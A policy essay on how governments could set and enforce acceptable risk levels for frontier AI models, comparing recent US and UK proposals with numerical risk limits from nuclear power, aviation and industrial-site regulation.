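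Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is the latest in a series of private members' bills introduced in the British Parliament to control AI. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have backed calls for a British ban, apparently on superintelligence.

A red line does not settle how much risk is acceptable from systems that stay below it. The pathogen model in the running example is not superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence would not limit the risk its developer could accept. Sanders and Casar would halt advanced development only until the new agency exists. The agency would then have to decide which of the remaining systems could go ahead and how much risk was too much.

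## The case for developers proposing and governments approving

From the start, developers would know far more about their models than the staff of the agency that Sanders and Casar want. Requiring approval would put the burden of proof on developers, as aviation and medicines regulators already do with manufacturers. Officials wouldn't have to foresee every way a model could go wrong, but developers would need their consent to go ahead.

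The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose specialists can only say that the pathogen model's yearly risk lies between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000. If the state has to prove that the model is dangerous, it can't, so the developer can release it. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, it can't release it until somebody narrows the range. The developer is best placed to do that because it has the model, the usage records and a commercial reason to pay for the research. Requiring approval would therefore reverse the effect of SB 53, under which uncertainty favours release.

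### From proposal to reassessment

In the pathogen example, the developer first proposes a yearly risk level of no more than 1 in 1,000 for an attack that kills 1,000 people. It then submits a safety case, whose main claim is that the model stays within that level. Three narrower claims support it: serious attempts occur no more than once every five years, the model raises the chance of success by no more than one percentage point, and the safeguards stop at least nine attempts in ten. Together they imply a yearly risk of at most 1 in 5,000.

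Each claim needs its own evidence. Intelligence assessments might support the first, and the second might need trials in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model. For the third, the developer could pay skilled testers to attack the safeguards. The developer would also have to defend assumptions that aren't in the arithmetic, for example that nobody can steal the model and run it without safeguards. Reviewers who reject the conclusion can then point to the claim they doubt, which is harder to do when the developer gives only a general assurance that the model is safe.

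In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which applies safety cases to the training stage. A safety case is harder to make this early because the developer has to predict the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.

Suppose that, during the review, government testers attack the safeguards themselves and get through twice in ten attempts rather than once. The estimated risk doubles to 1 in 2,500, which is still within the proposed level. The agency might approve the release on the condition that the developer keeps the model on its own servers and reports each month the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. If that share rises above three in ten, which would put the risk at about 1 in 1,700, the developer must suspend access.

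The agency then issues its decision with reasons, and the developer can appeal. If only developers can appeal, courts will never review approvals that were too lax. Legislators could correct this by letting another public body, or people exposed to the risk, challenge an approval.

Finally, the agency has to reassess the model when it changes. Suppose the developer connects the model to software that plans laboratory experiments, and the model now raises an attacker's chance of success by three percentage points instead of one. With safeguards that miss two attempts in ten, the yearly risk is now 0.2 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 830, which exceeds the developer's approved level. An approval therefore has to cover a particular version of the model with particular tools. But developers update their models too often for a full review of every update, so somebody has to define which changes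 are large enough to require a new one.

### Approving the level, the evidence or the model

When officials approve a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, they agree that this level is tolerable, and the developer can then apply it to all its models. The public learns how much risk the government has accepted, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that any particular model stays within that level.

When officials approve the evidence, they agree that the safety case supports its risk estimate. A scientific body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could do this without taking a position on whether 1 in 1,000 is the right tolerance. The developer would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

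Deciding whether to approve a single model requires both judgements, but the decision may not reveal either of them. A developer that is refused without explanation can't tell whether it should find better evidence or build a safer model. The public also can't tell from an unexplained approval how much risk officials thought they were accepting.

### Who defines "unacceptable" in Amodei's proposals

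*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most prominent recent case for letting the state block models. He argues that transparency laws were right while the risks were unclear but are now too weak. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A government agency or authorised private organisations would test each model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if "it is determined, in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". That sentence doesn't specify who decides or what makes a risk unacceptable.

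The company's accompanying policy paper (Anthropic, 2026) lists several ways to design the blocking power, and in each the agency acts on specific violations. One violation occurs when a developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation finds that its models pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite their safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, ban the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The developer wouldn't need permission before each release, so this falls short of a full approval scheme.

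Anthropic also offers an optional safeguard against overreach, "cabined discretion", which would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Suppose the agency's scientists put the pathogen model's risk at 1 in 500, while the evaluator puts it at 1 in 5,000 and doesn't consider that significant. The agency could object that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access. But if the evaluator had done the work properly, the agency would have to accept the result.

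The restriction would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but it would also let an evaluator hired by the developer decide what "significant" means. Anthropic recognises that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would remove the developer's influence over the choice of evaluator, but a private organisation would still decide what counts as significant.

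On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), authorities could follow clear procedures to halt a model's training and internal use, as well as its release, if the model posed a risk unacceptable to society. Under this wording, the standard is at least what society will tolerate rather than what an evaluator will. But clear procedures only settle how officials decide. Somebody would still have to work out how much risk society accepts, and Amodei's remark that careful choices can make the risks "very small" doesn't specify a level.

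The fifth principle offers part of an answer. As InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes it, the state could block a model's training or use when the model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in its protections. The approval scheme would then include a hazard scale, which implies a level of risk that is tolerated.

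Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. It can defend the difference on the grounds that a legal requirement would delay its rivals too. The difference also shows that a developer may support more caution in law than it would adopt alone.

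The proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Some of the criticism comes from people who want stricter rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes mandatory risk reports but asks who would decide whether they were good enough. thezvi also doubts that any specification would be hard for a determined company to game, and says that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one. Safety cases can be gamed too, because a developer chooses which arguments to present and reviewers can miss a danger that the document never mentions. Reviewers therefore need the power to run their own tests and question staff.

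### The FRONTIER Act's two tests

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026; LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Accounts that give an earlier date may refer to the Great American AI Act, a broader draft from early June by the same two members. LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January.

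Unlike SB 53, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable risk. A developer's safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Congress would therefore choose the test, although in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly aims for the benefits of the company's models to exceed their costs.

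This test could be very permissive. With its safeguards, the pathogen model causes an average of 0.2 deaths a year, which is a cost of $2 million if an assessor values each life at $10 million. Without safeguards, it causes an average of two deaths a year, which is a cost of $20 million. A successful frontier model could easily be worth more than that to its users, so it might pass with no safeguards. If the benefits were worth $5 billion a year, they would equal the cost of 500 deaths, and the model could pass with a nearly 50% chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

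An assessor could avoid this result by giving extra weight to large disasters. The bill doesn't tell assessors to multiply deaths by probabilities, so it permits this extra weight, but it doesn't require it. It also doesn't specify whose benefits count. Unlike the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, the bill would let a developer leave out a cheap safeguard that would save lives if the benefits already outweighed the risk.

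Private assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would apply the test to developers. Each assessor would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could grant it only if the assessor's proposed benchmarks and methods were adequate to ensure an acceptable level of risk.

Only the largest companies would face that judgement. The bill's "very large" category covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that auditors would check large developers outside this category against frameworks the companies had chosen themselves. Each company would name its own risk thresholds in its framework, as it does under SB 53, although the Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

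An unfavourable assessment wouldn't automatically stop a model. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix the problems, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether the plan was good enough. A developer that failed to hire an assessor or to respond could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill leaves later regulations to specify when corrective action is mandatory.

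The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model under the bill's other test, "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor that found such a risk would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

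These rules put the burden of proof on the government, whereas an approval scheme would put it on the developer. If the Secretary is unsure or does nothing, the developer can proceed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes the procedure as the only way any federal official can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The President couldn't use another law to impose a stricter standard on those grounds.

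How often the Secretary could use the power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any "foreseeable and material" risk of sufficiently large harm. A Secretary who considered a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year material could call the pathogen model a present risk on the day of its release. Another, who read "imminent" in its everyday sense, would wait for signs that somebody was preparing an attack. The yearly risk allowed under the two readings could differ by a factor of thousands.

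### Testing before release

A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, puts more weight on oversight before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a certain level of computing power to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market. The programme's scope would be much broader than catastrophic risk. Legisletter's *S. 2938* reports that it would also consider serious damage to civil liberties, jobs and economic competition.

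The bill would require developers to submit models for testing, but it does not define a passing result. If the department found that the pathogen model's safeguards missed two attempts in ten, officials would need another rule to decide whether to object. The bill may eventually lead to one, since the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for a permanent framework within 360 days and update it at least once a year. Congress would then see test results before it had to decide what counts as passing, which suits a field with little data. Until then, developers would face mandatory tests without knowing what result was good enough.

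Senators have also discussed a duty of care, which would require developers to take the precautions that a reasonably careful company would. Courts would ultimately decide whether developers had done so, as they would have under California's vetoed SB 1047. The duty could encourage developers to prepare safety cases, since a written argument would help them in court, but no official would have to accept the argument before release.

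Like SB 53, the federal bills define severity more precisely than likelihood. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that US bills define catastrophic risk by high numbers of deaths or large economic losses.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's June order on voluntary federal reviews, Executive Order 14409, led to an unpublished framework that gives officials access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step towards a greater role for government.

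A month is long enough for government testers to find weaknesses that a company has missed. If they broke through the pathogen model's safeguards twice in ten attempts, they could tell the developer privately and suggest improvements. But outsiders don't know what result would worry the testers, so a release after 30 days could mean that the testers were satisfied, that the developer ignored their concerns, or that they didn't finish. And since the scheme is voluntary, the government couldn't refuse permission. The developer chooses the level of risk, although the public may assume that the government has approved it.

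OpenAI's June blueprint would make the testing compulsory. But Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the blueprint gives the government no power to block a model that does badly on the tests.

| Proposal | Test | Who applies it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Developer or independent evaluator; an agency acts on the finding | Fines, a ban on further releases, limits on models in use |
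| Amodei's November principles | Risk unacceptable to society; protections that match capabilities | Public authority, after official or licensed testing | A halt to training, internal use or release |
| FRONTIER Act, assessments | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed private assessor | Recommended corrections |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | Suspension for a limited, renewable period |
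| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Participation in testing | Department of Energy | No release without testing |
| Executive Order 14409 | None published | Federal officials | Developer can release anyway |

### Whether decisions can build a standard

If no law states a risk level, an approving agency can refuse one developer what it allowed another. Officials may become stricter after a frightening story or more lenient when the economy is weak. Companies can't plan for an unwritten standard, and voters can't judge whether it is too lax. In one example of official discretion, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models on national security grounds, as the Miami Herald recounts.

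Defenders of approval can reply that a series of decisions can create a standard, as court judgments do. Suppose an agency approves two models with yearly risks of 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 5,000 and refuses one at 1 in 1,500. If the models are otherwise similar, developers can infer that the limit lies between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 5,000. A decision on a model at 1 in 3,000 would narrow the range. The agency could learn from each case, whereas a legislature that fixed a number at the start would be choosing it with almost no experience.

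This works only if the agency publishes its reasons, estimates each model's risk in the same way and explains any departure from earlier decisions. Anthropic suggests a related rule, that an agency hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards. The main obstacle is secrecy. A detailed explanation of why safeguards failed could help attackers, so officials may have to remove the most useful parts of a decision. They could still publish the estimated risk and the level they applied, since neither figure reveals how to build a weapon.

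The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would produce an uneven record of what risk is acceptable. The Secretary would have to publish final emergency orders, with redactions, but these would concern only models that seemed extremely dangerous, so they would show what the government wouldn't tolerate but little about milder cases. Developers would also publish redacted versions of their assessments, which licensed assessors would have to produce at least every six months. These could reveal a pattern if assessors measured benefits the same way, but one might count only lives saved while another included company profits. The Under Secretary could revoke an assessor's licence if the models it had assessed fell short of the acceptable level, and the reasons for these decisions might gradually define that level.

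The first decisions would matter most, but officials would make them with the least experience and under pressure from a developer with a finished model. If officials approved the pathogen model at a risk of 1 in 5,000, every later applicant could ask for approval at the same level, and the combined risk could grow to a total that nobody had approved.

An agency could reduce this problem by publishing a provisional risk level, and a cap on total risk, before its first decision. It could then revise both after a few years of cases. Developers would know what to aim for, and anyone could see when officials had made an exception. Developers would still have to prove that their models were safe enough, but the government would now set the level.

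## How public limits were set for nuclear power, aviation and industrial sites

Regulators in older industries have published risk levels of this kind, and supporters of a limit for AI often cite them. Those regulators usually took decades to choose a number, and several of the best-known numbers are not legal requirements.

### Reactors before anyone could calculate the risk

In 1954 the US Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear reactors but didn't define it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes how the agency and its predecessor put the phrase into practice. For two decades their engineers imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several layers of defence, such as a containment building around the reactor. They couldn't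 estimate how likely an accident was, because they had too little operating experience and no method for doing so. Each time the agencies licensed a reactor, they therefore accepted some remaining risk that nobody had calculated, as AI developers do today when they rely on capability thresholds.

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) introduced the method in 1975. Its engineers started from a failure, such as a broken pipe, and traced which safety systems would also have to fail before the reactor's core melted. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when needed, that sequence melts a core once in 100,000 years. The engineers added up the chances of all the sequences they could identify and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor.

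Critics doubted that anyone could know this so precisely. In 1978 a review group commissioned by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. If the estimate was right, the roughly 60 US reactors then running had only about a 1 in 100 chance of such an accident in the three and a half years after the study. The accident didn't disprove the estimate, but it made the estimate harder to believe. It also helped the method's reputation, because the study had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major dangers, and both contributed to the accident.

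Risk estimates could still change a great deal later. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group critical of the industry's safety record, gives the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident. Recalculation reduced that estimate to only twice as likely.

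### How the NRC chose 0.1%

Experts had suggested limits before WASH-1400. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed that the acceptable frequency of an accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it would release. In 1973 US regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. But the NRC began work on an official goal only after Three Mile Island, when its expert advisory committee and a presidential commission both urged it to explain how safe reactors had to be. The advisory committee conceded that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought that numbers would provide a standard for that judgement.

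In 1980 the committee published trial limits, some based on the risks of coal power. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours of electricity. It therefore proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two.

The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, based its limit on how often the country could tolerate another accident like Three Mile Island. It decided on once in several decades across all the reactors it expected to be running, and translated this into a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to each reactor's core. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one such accident a century on average, and 250 would have one every 40 years. The group argued that such a limit would spare people near the plants frightening events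 and reduce the industry's financial risk.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held two workshops on safety goals in 1981 with industry, public interest groups and academics. It published draft goals in 1982 and tried out a revised version for two years. Congress had left the choice of goals to the NRC's commissioners, whom the president appoints, and they adopted the final version in August 1986, seven years after the Three Mile Island accident.

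Under the goals, nuclear plants should not add significantly to people's risks, and two numerical limits define "significantly." For an average person living within a mile of a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. Later industry guidance translates these limits into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. The first figure implies that an American's chance of dying in some other accident was about 1 in 2,000 a year.

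The commissioners explained that 0.1% was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern about the plant, but that exceeding it would not necessarily pose a significant extra risk. Many companies had wanted 1%. A reactor study could not have settled the disagreement, which was about how much risk neighbours should have to accept.

### What the American goals require

During the trial period, NRC staff could not use the goals in licensing, and nobody could litigate them in the agency's hearings. The final policy allowed staff to consider them as one factor in a licensing decision but not as the only basis for it. In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. NRC staff wrote in a 2000 paper that the policy "was not a regulation".

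The limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage has a similar status. The commissioners included a version in their drafts, dropped it in 1986, and then endorsed it in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging their rules on accident prevention. Behrens and Özcan present it as a level US operators must show they meet, but the NRC history contradicts this.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 a year still affects decisions. The agency must show a substantial gain in safety before it can make the owner of an existing plant add equipment beyond what adequate protection requires. Reducing the risk of core damage by 1 in 10,000 a year clearly qualifies. If a plant's risk is above that figure, the agency expects any changes the owner proposes to lower the risk or leave it unchanged.

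One guideline in the 1986 policy proved unusable. It suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation. Staff spent several years trying to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to support, and the commissioners let them stop. A government that set separate limits for an AI model's abilities, its safeguards and the resulting deaths could also end up with inconsistent limits unless it derived each one from the others.

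The American experience also suggests that companies don't always treat a limit as permission to take more risk. Reactor designers adopted their own goal for new plants of a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage a year, ten times stricter than the benchmark. The NRC welcomed the goal but declined to make it a requirement. However, the industry called it an "investment protection goal", since a meltdown destroys an expensive reactor even if it hurts nobody. AI developers may have less reason to go beyond a limit, because a developer whose model helps a terrorist may face lawsuits and lose customers but would still have the model.

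In 2026 the NRC created an optional licensing route for new reactors, known as Part 53, which requires a measure of overall risk. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) called this a departure from how the agency had used such measures before. The rule sets no number for overall risk. Applicants propose a measure and a target, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that both the design and its safety controls must satisfy measures the agency finds acceptable. When a member of the public asked for a number, NRC (2026) replied that the 1986 goals were one acceptable approach and that applicants could suggest others. In August the agency issued a draft guide on how to develop such measures and targets, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial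 Nuclear Plants* (2026).

After 40 years with published goals, the NRC has moved towards approving risk levels that applicants propose. Applicants know roughly what the agency will accept because of the 1986 goals, but the first applicants to an AI regulator would have no such guide.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators could start from a long record of accidents. Historical evidence suggested that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, according to the training company Sassofia (2024). About 10% of these accidents resulted from failures in the aircraft's own systems, such as flight controls. Regulators reasoned that new designs should do no worse, so all system failures together should cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours.

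A manufacturer can't easily apply that total to one part of an aircraft, so regulators divided it. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that they assumed a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Each condition could then account for a hundredth of the total:

1 in 1 million × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

The starting accident rate came from experience, but the figure of 100 failure conditions was an assumed round number. An aircraft with 200 such conditions could meet the limit for each and still have twice the intended accident rate. The calculation also leaves out the 90% of accidents not caused by system failures, so an aircraft that meets the limit can still crash because of a pilot's mistake.

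In the United States, the binding aviation regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" but gives no number. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the term in guidance, and Koessler and colleagues trace the one-in-a-billion figure to the 1988 version. The first version, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), says that aircraft systems had become so complex that engineers could no longer always judge them from conventional analysis, tests and historical data.

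No manufacturer can test for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. Suppose an aircraft has two systems that can each steer it, one failing once in 100,000 hours and the other once in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that both systems fail in the same hour is 1 in a billion. But if one in every 100 failures of the first system has a cause, such as a fire, that also disables the second, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) therefore warns that any single design principle, such as having a backup, is seldom enough, and that a safe design usually combines several.

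The current version, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, also has a section on justifying the assumptions, data and methods behind such calculations. The FAA delegates part of the job of checking this work to manufacturers such as Boeing. If the accident record later shows that a type of aircraft crashes more often than predicted, investigators can find out why and regulators can ground it.

AI developers also combine safeguards. If a model's refusals and a separate filter each miss one attempt in ten, and they fail independently, together they should miss one in 100. But an attacker will look for wording that gets past both, so the failures may not be independent.

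### Britain's limits and the Dutch contours

In 1987 the report of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) state what levels of risk it considered tolerable. The HSE did so the following year and later extended its approach to other industries. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as intolerable in almost all circumstances, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator now applies the two figures for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, to each plant.

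These limits protect individuals, so they don't control how many people one accident could kill. In 2001 the HSE published a separate criterion of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. It based the figure on its studies of Canvey Island, an area of oil and gas installations on the Thames estuary, and on the risk that society had been prepared to tolerate there. The criterion therefore reflects an earlier political decision about one place, and a regulator that scales it up to 1,000 or 8 billion deaths is relying on a decision that nobody made with such events in mind.

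All these numbers are guidance. The binding rule is the duty in a 1974 law to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, which courts interpret using a test from a 1949 coal-mining case. Behrens and Özcan describe how nuclear operators submit safety cases to show that they have met this duty, and how the regulator judges each plant individually. Britain combines a published upper level of risk with case-by-case approval, which is close to how a provisional limit for AI would work.

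The Netherlands went further and put a numerical risk limit into law. In 2000 an explosion at a fireworks depot in Enschede killed 23 people and destroyed a residential district. A 2004 decree turned an existing policy guideline into a legal limit for dangerous industrial sites. Officials calculate the yearly chance that an accident would kill an unprotected person who stayed at a given spot all the time. They draw a contour around the site where this chance is 1 in a million, and homes, schools and hospitals generally have to be outside it.

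The decree's limit is easier to enforce because the government also prescribes how to calculate it. Companies and local authorities use the same software and the same assumptions about how often tanks and pipes fail, so a company can't satisfy the limit by choosing a more optimistic model. The shared model can still be wrong, but officials can correct it once for everyone. An AI regulator could similarly publish one estimate of how often people attempt biological attacks and require every developer to use it.

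The Netherlands has the firmest limit on risk to individuals, but it treats large accidents more flexibly. Industrial sites have only a reference value, under which an accident with ten times the deaths should be 100 times less likely. Local authorities can allow a higher risk if they explain why, which leaves the limit for catastrophes to political judgement.

| Body | Number | Experience when it was chosen | Legal force | How a company shows that it complies |
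|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | At most 0.1% added to existing fatality risks (1986) | Nearly 30 years of US nuclear power | Advisory | Model |
| NRC | Core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year (1990) | Over 30 years of US nuclear power | Advisory | Model |
| FAA | At most 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition (1988) | 30 years of US passenger jets | Binding words, advisory number | Model, with the accident record as a later test |
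| HSE | 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public (1988) | Over 30 years of British nuclear power | Advisory, with a binding duty to reduce risk | Model and engineering argument |
| HSE | 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths (2001) | Decades of oil, gas and chemical sites | Advisory, with the same duty | Model and engineering argument |
| Dutch government | 1 in a million a year for a person near an industrial site (2004) | Decades of chemical sites | Binding | Model that the government prescribes |

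### What AI regulators could copy

In every row, companies mainly use risk models to show that they comply, because the accidents that matter most are too rare to count. So a lack of catastrophes to count is not in itself a reason to reject a limit for AI. But the risk models in these older industries draw on plentiful data about smaller failures. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure the rate, and their failures don't adapt to get around safety systems. AI developers can also collect data on failed safeguards, but the people trying to get past them learn from each attempt.

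A reactor or an airliner also has a known list of parts and one main purpose, and its owner needs permission for important changes. Customers can connect an AI model to new tools after its release and use it for tasks its developer never tested. Engineers could assume 100 dangerous failure conditions for an airliner because they had a good idea of what it does, but nobody has a comparable list of failure conditions for a general-purpose model.

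The omission of deliberate attacks is a more serious gap. The NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks, and it promised to keep them very low by other means. The aviation calculation covers systems that fail on their own, not hijackings. In the pathogen example, the whole risk comes from people who intend harm. The nuclear precedent for such a risk is mandatory security measures without a number, which resemble a public hazard scale more than a numeric limit.

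Limits on individual risk also work badly for harm that could fall on anyone. Near a reactor, the same few thousand people bear most of the danger, so protecting the most exposed person protects the rest. But an attack with an engineered pathogen could kill people anywhere in the country. If all 340 million Americans were equally exposed, an individual limit of 1 in 2 million a year would permit an average of 170 deaths a year, or an attack that kills 1,000 people about every six years. It would also permit a 1 in 2 million chance each year that everyone dies. A limit for AI would therefore have to cover the total deaths an event could cause, and the precedents for such limits are weaker. The NRC adopted no number for total deaths, and the British and Dutch figures for large industrial accidents are advisory.

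### Whether AI is too young for a limit

Supporters of an early limit can reply that people also debated numerical limits for nuclear power when they had little experience with it. Farmer made his proposal only 11 years after Britain's first commercial nuclear station opened. US regulatory staff suggested a figure of one in a million two years before WASH-1400 gave them a way to check it. The advisory committee published its trial limits in 1980 while warning that independent estimates of the same risk could differ significantly. If they had all waited for reliable estimates, the NRC would have had no proposed limits to test or revise.

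This reply justifies publishing a number early, but not enforcing it. The regulators who stated a goal refused to make it a licensing requirement, and in 1990, after more than 30 years of experience, they still thought the estimates were too uncertain for that. An AI regulator that followed them would publish a risk tolerance, try it out for a couple of years and use it to judge whether capability thresholds and required safeguards were strict enough. Koessler and colleagues recommend something similar, and they cite US nuclear regulators as a rare example of using a risk threshold to decide which safeguards to require.

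The NRC could make its risk limit advisory because its other powers were binding. Every reactor needed a licence and had to meet detailed rules on design, staffing and emergency plans, whether or not anyone had calculated its risk. Frontier AI developers in the United States need no licence to train or release a model. If the government set an advisory limit for them, the public would know how much risk it considered acceptable, but a developer that exceeded the limit could carry on unless Congress also gave a regulator the power to refuse permission.

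## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough to enforce a limit

A regulator with the power to refuse permission would also need to know which models exceed the limit. Its estimates can be imprecise, as long as the error is small compared with the gap between a model's risk and the limit. Suppose the pathogen model's estimated yearly risk is 1 in 5,000, and the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. If the limit is 1 in 2 million, the model exceeds it even at the low end of that range, 1 in 50,000, which is 40 times the limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the true risk could be above or below it, so the regulator can't tell whether the developer is complying.

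### What a clean record can show

The simplest evidence of safety would be years of use without a catastrophe. Suppose catastrophes occur at random at a yearly rate *r* for each model in use. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the regulator needs a record so long that a rate of *r* would have left only a 5% chance of no catastrophe:

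e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ r

Showing from past use alone that a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is probably below a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year would take about 300,000 system-years without a catastrophe, where one system-year is one model in use for one year. If developers kept 100 models in use, this would take 3,000 years. Three years without a catastrophe would show only that the annual risk per model is probably below 1 in 100, which is 1,000 times the limit. The calculation also assumes that models, safeguards and attackers stay the same, but all of them change within months.

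Officials would learn much more from a single catastrophe. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of a catastrophe in those first 300 system-years would be only 0.3%, so one would be strong evidence that somebody had underestimated the risk. Officials could therefore have grounds to reject a low estimate long before they have enough experience to confirm one. Until then, they have to rely on models and judgement, as nuclear regulators do.

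### Building a risk model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives nine worked examples. The team, led by SaferAI, starts each with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal group that holds a small company's data to ransom. It then estimates the yearly harm without AI by multiplying the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

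In an invented example, fifty groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000, so the yearly harm is $10 million. If AI brings in ten more groups, lets each group make 25 attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the harm grows to $22.5 million. The model's added risk is the difference, $12.5 million. No factor rose by more than half, but together the increases more than doubled the harm. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who estimates each of the four factors at twice its true value will get a total 16 times too high.

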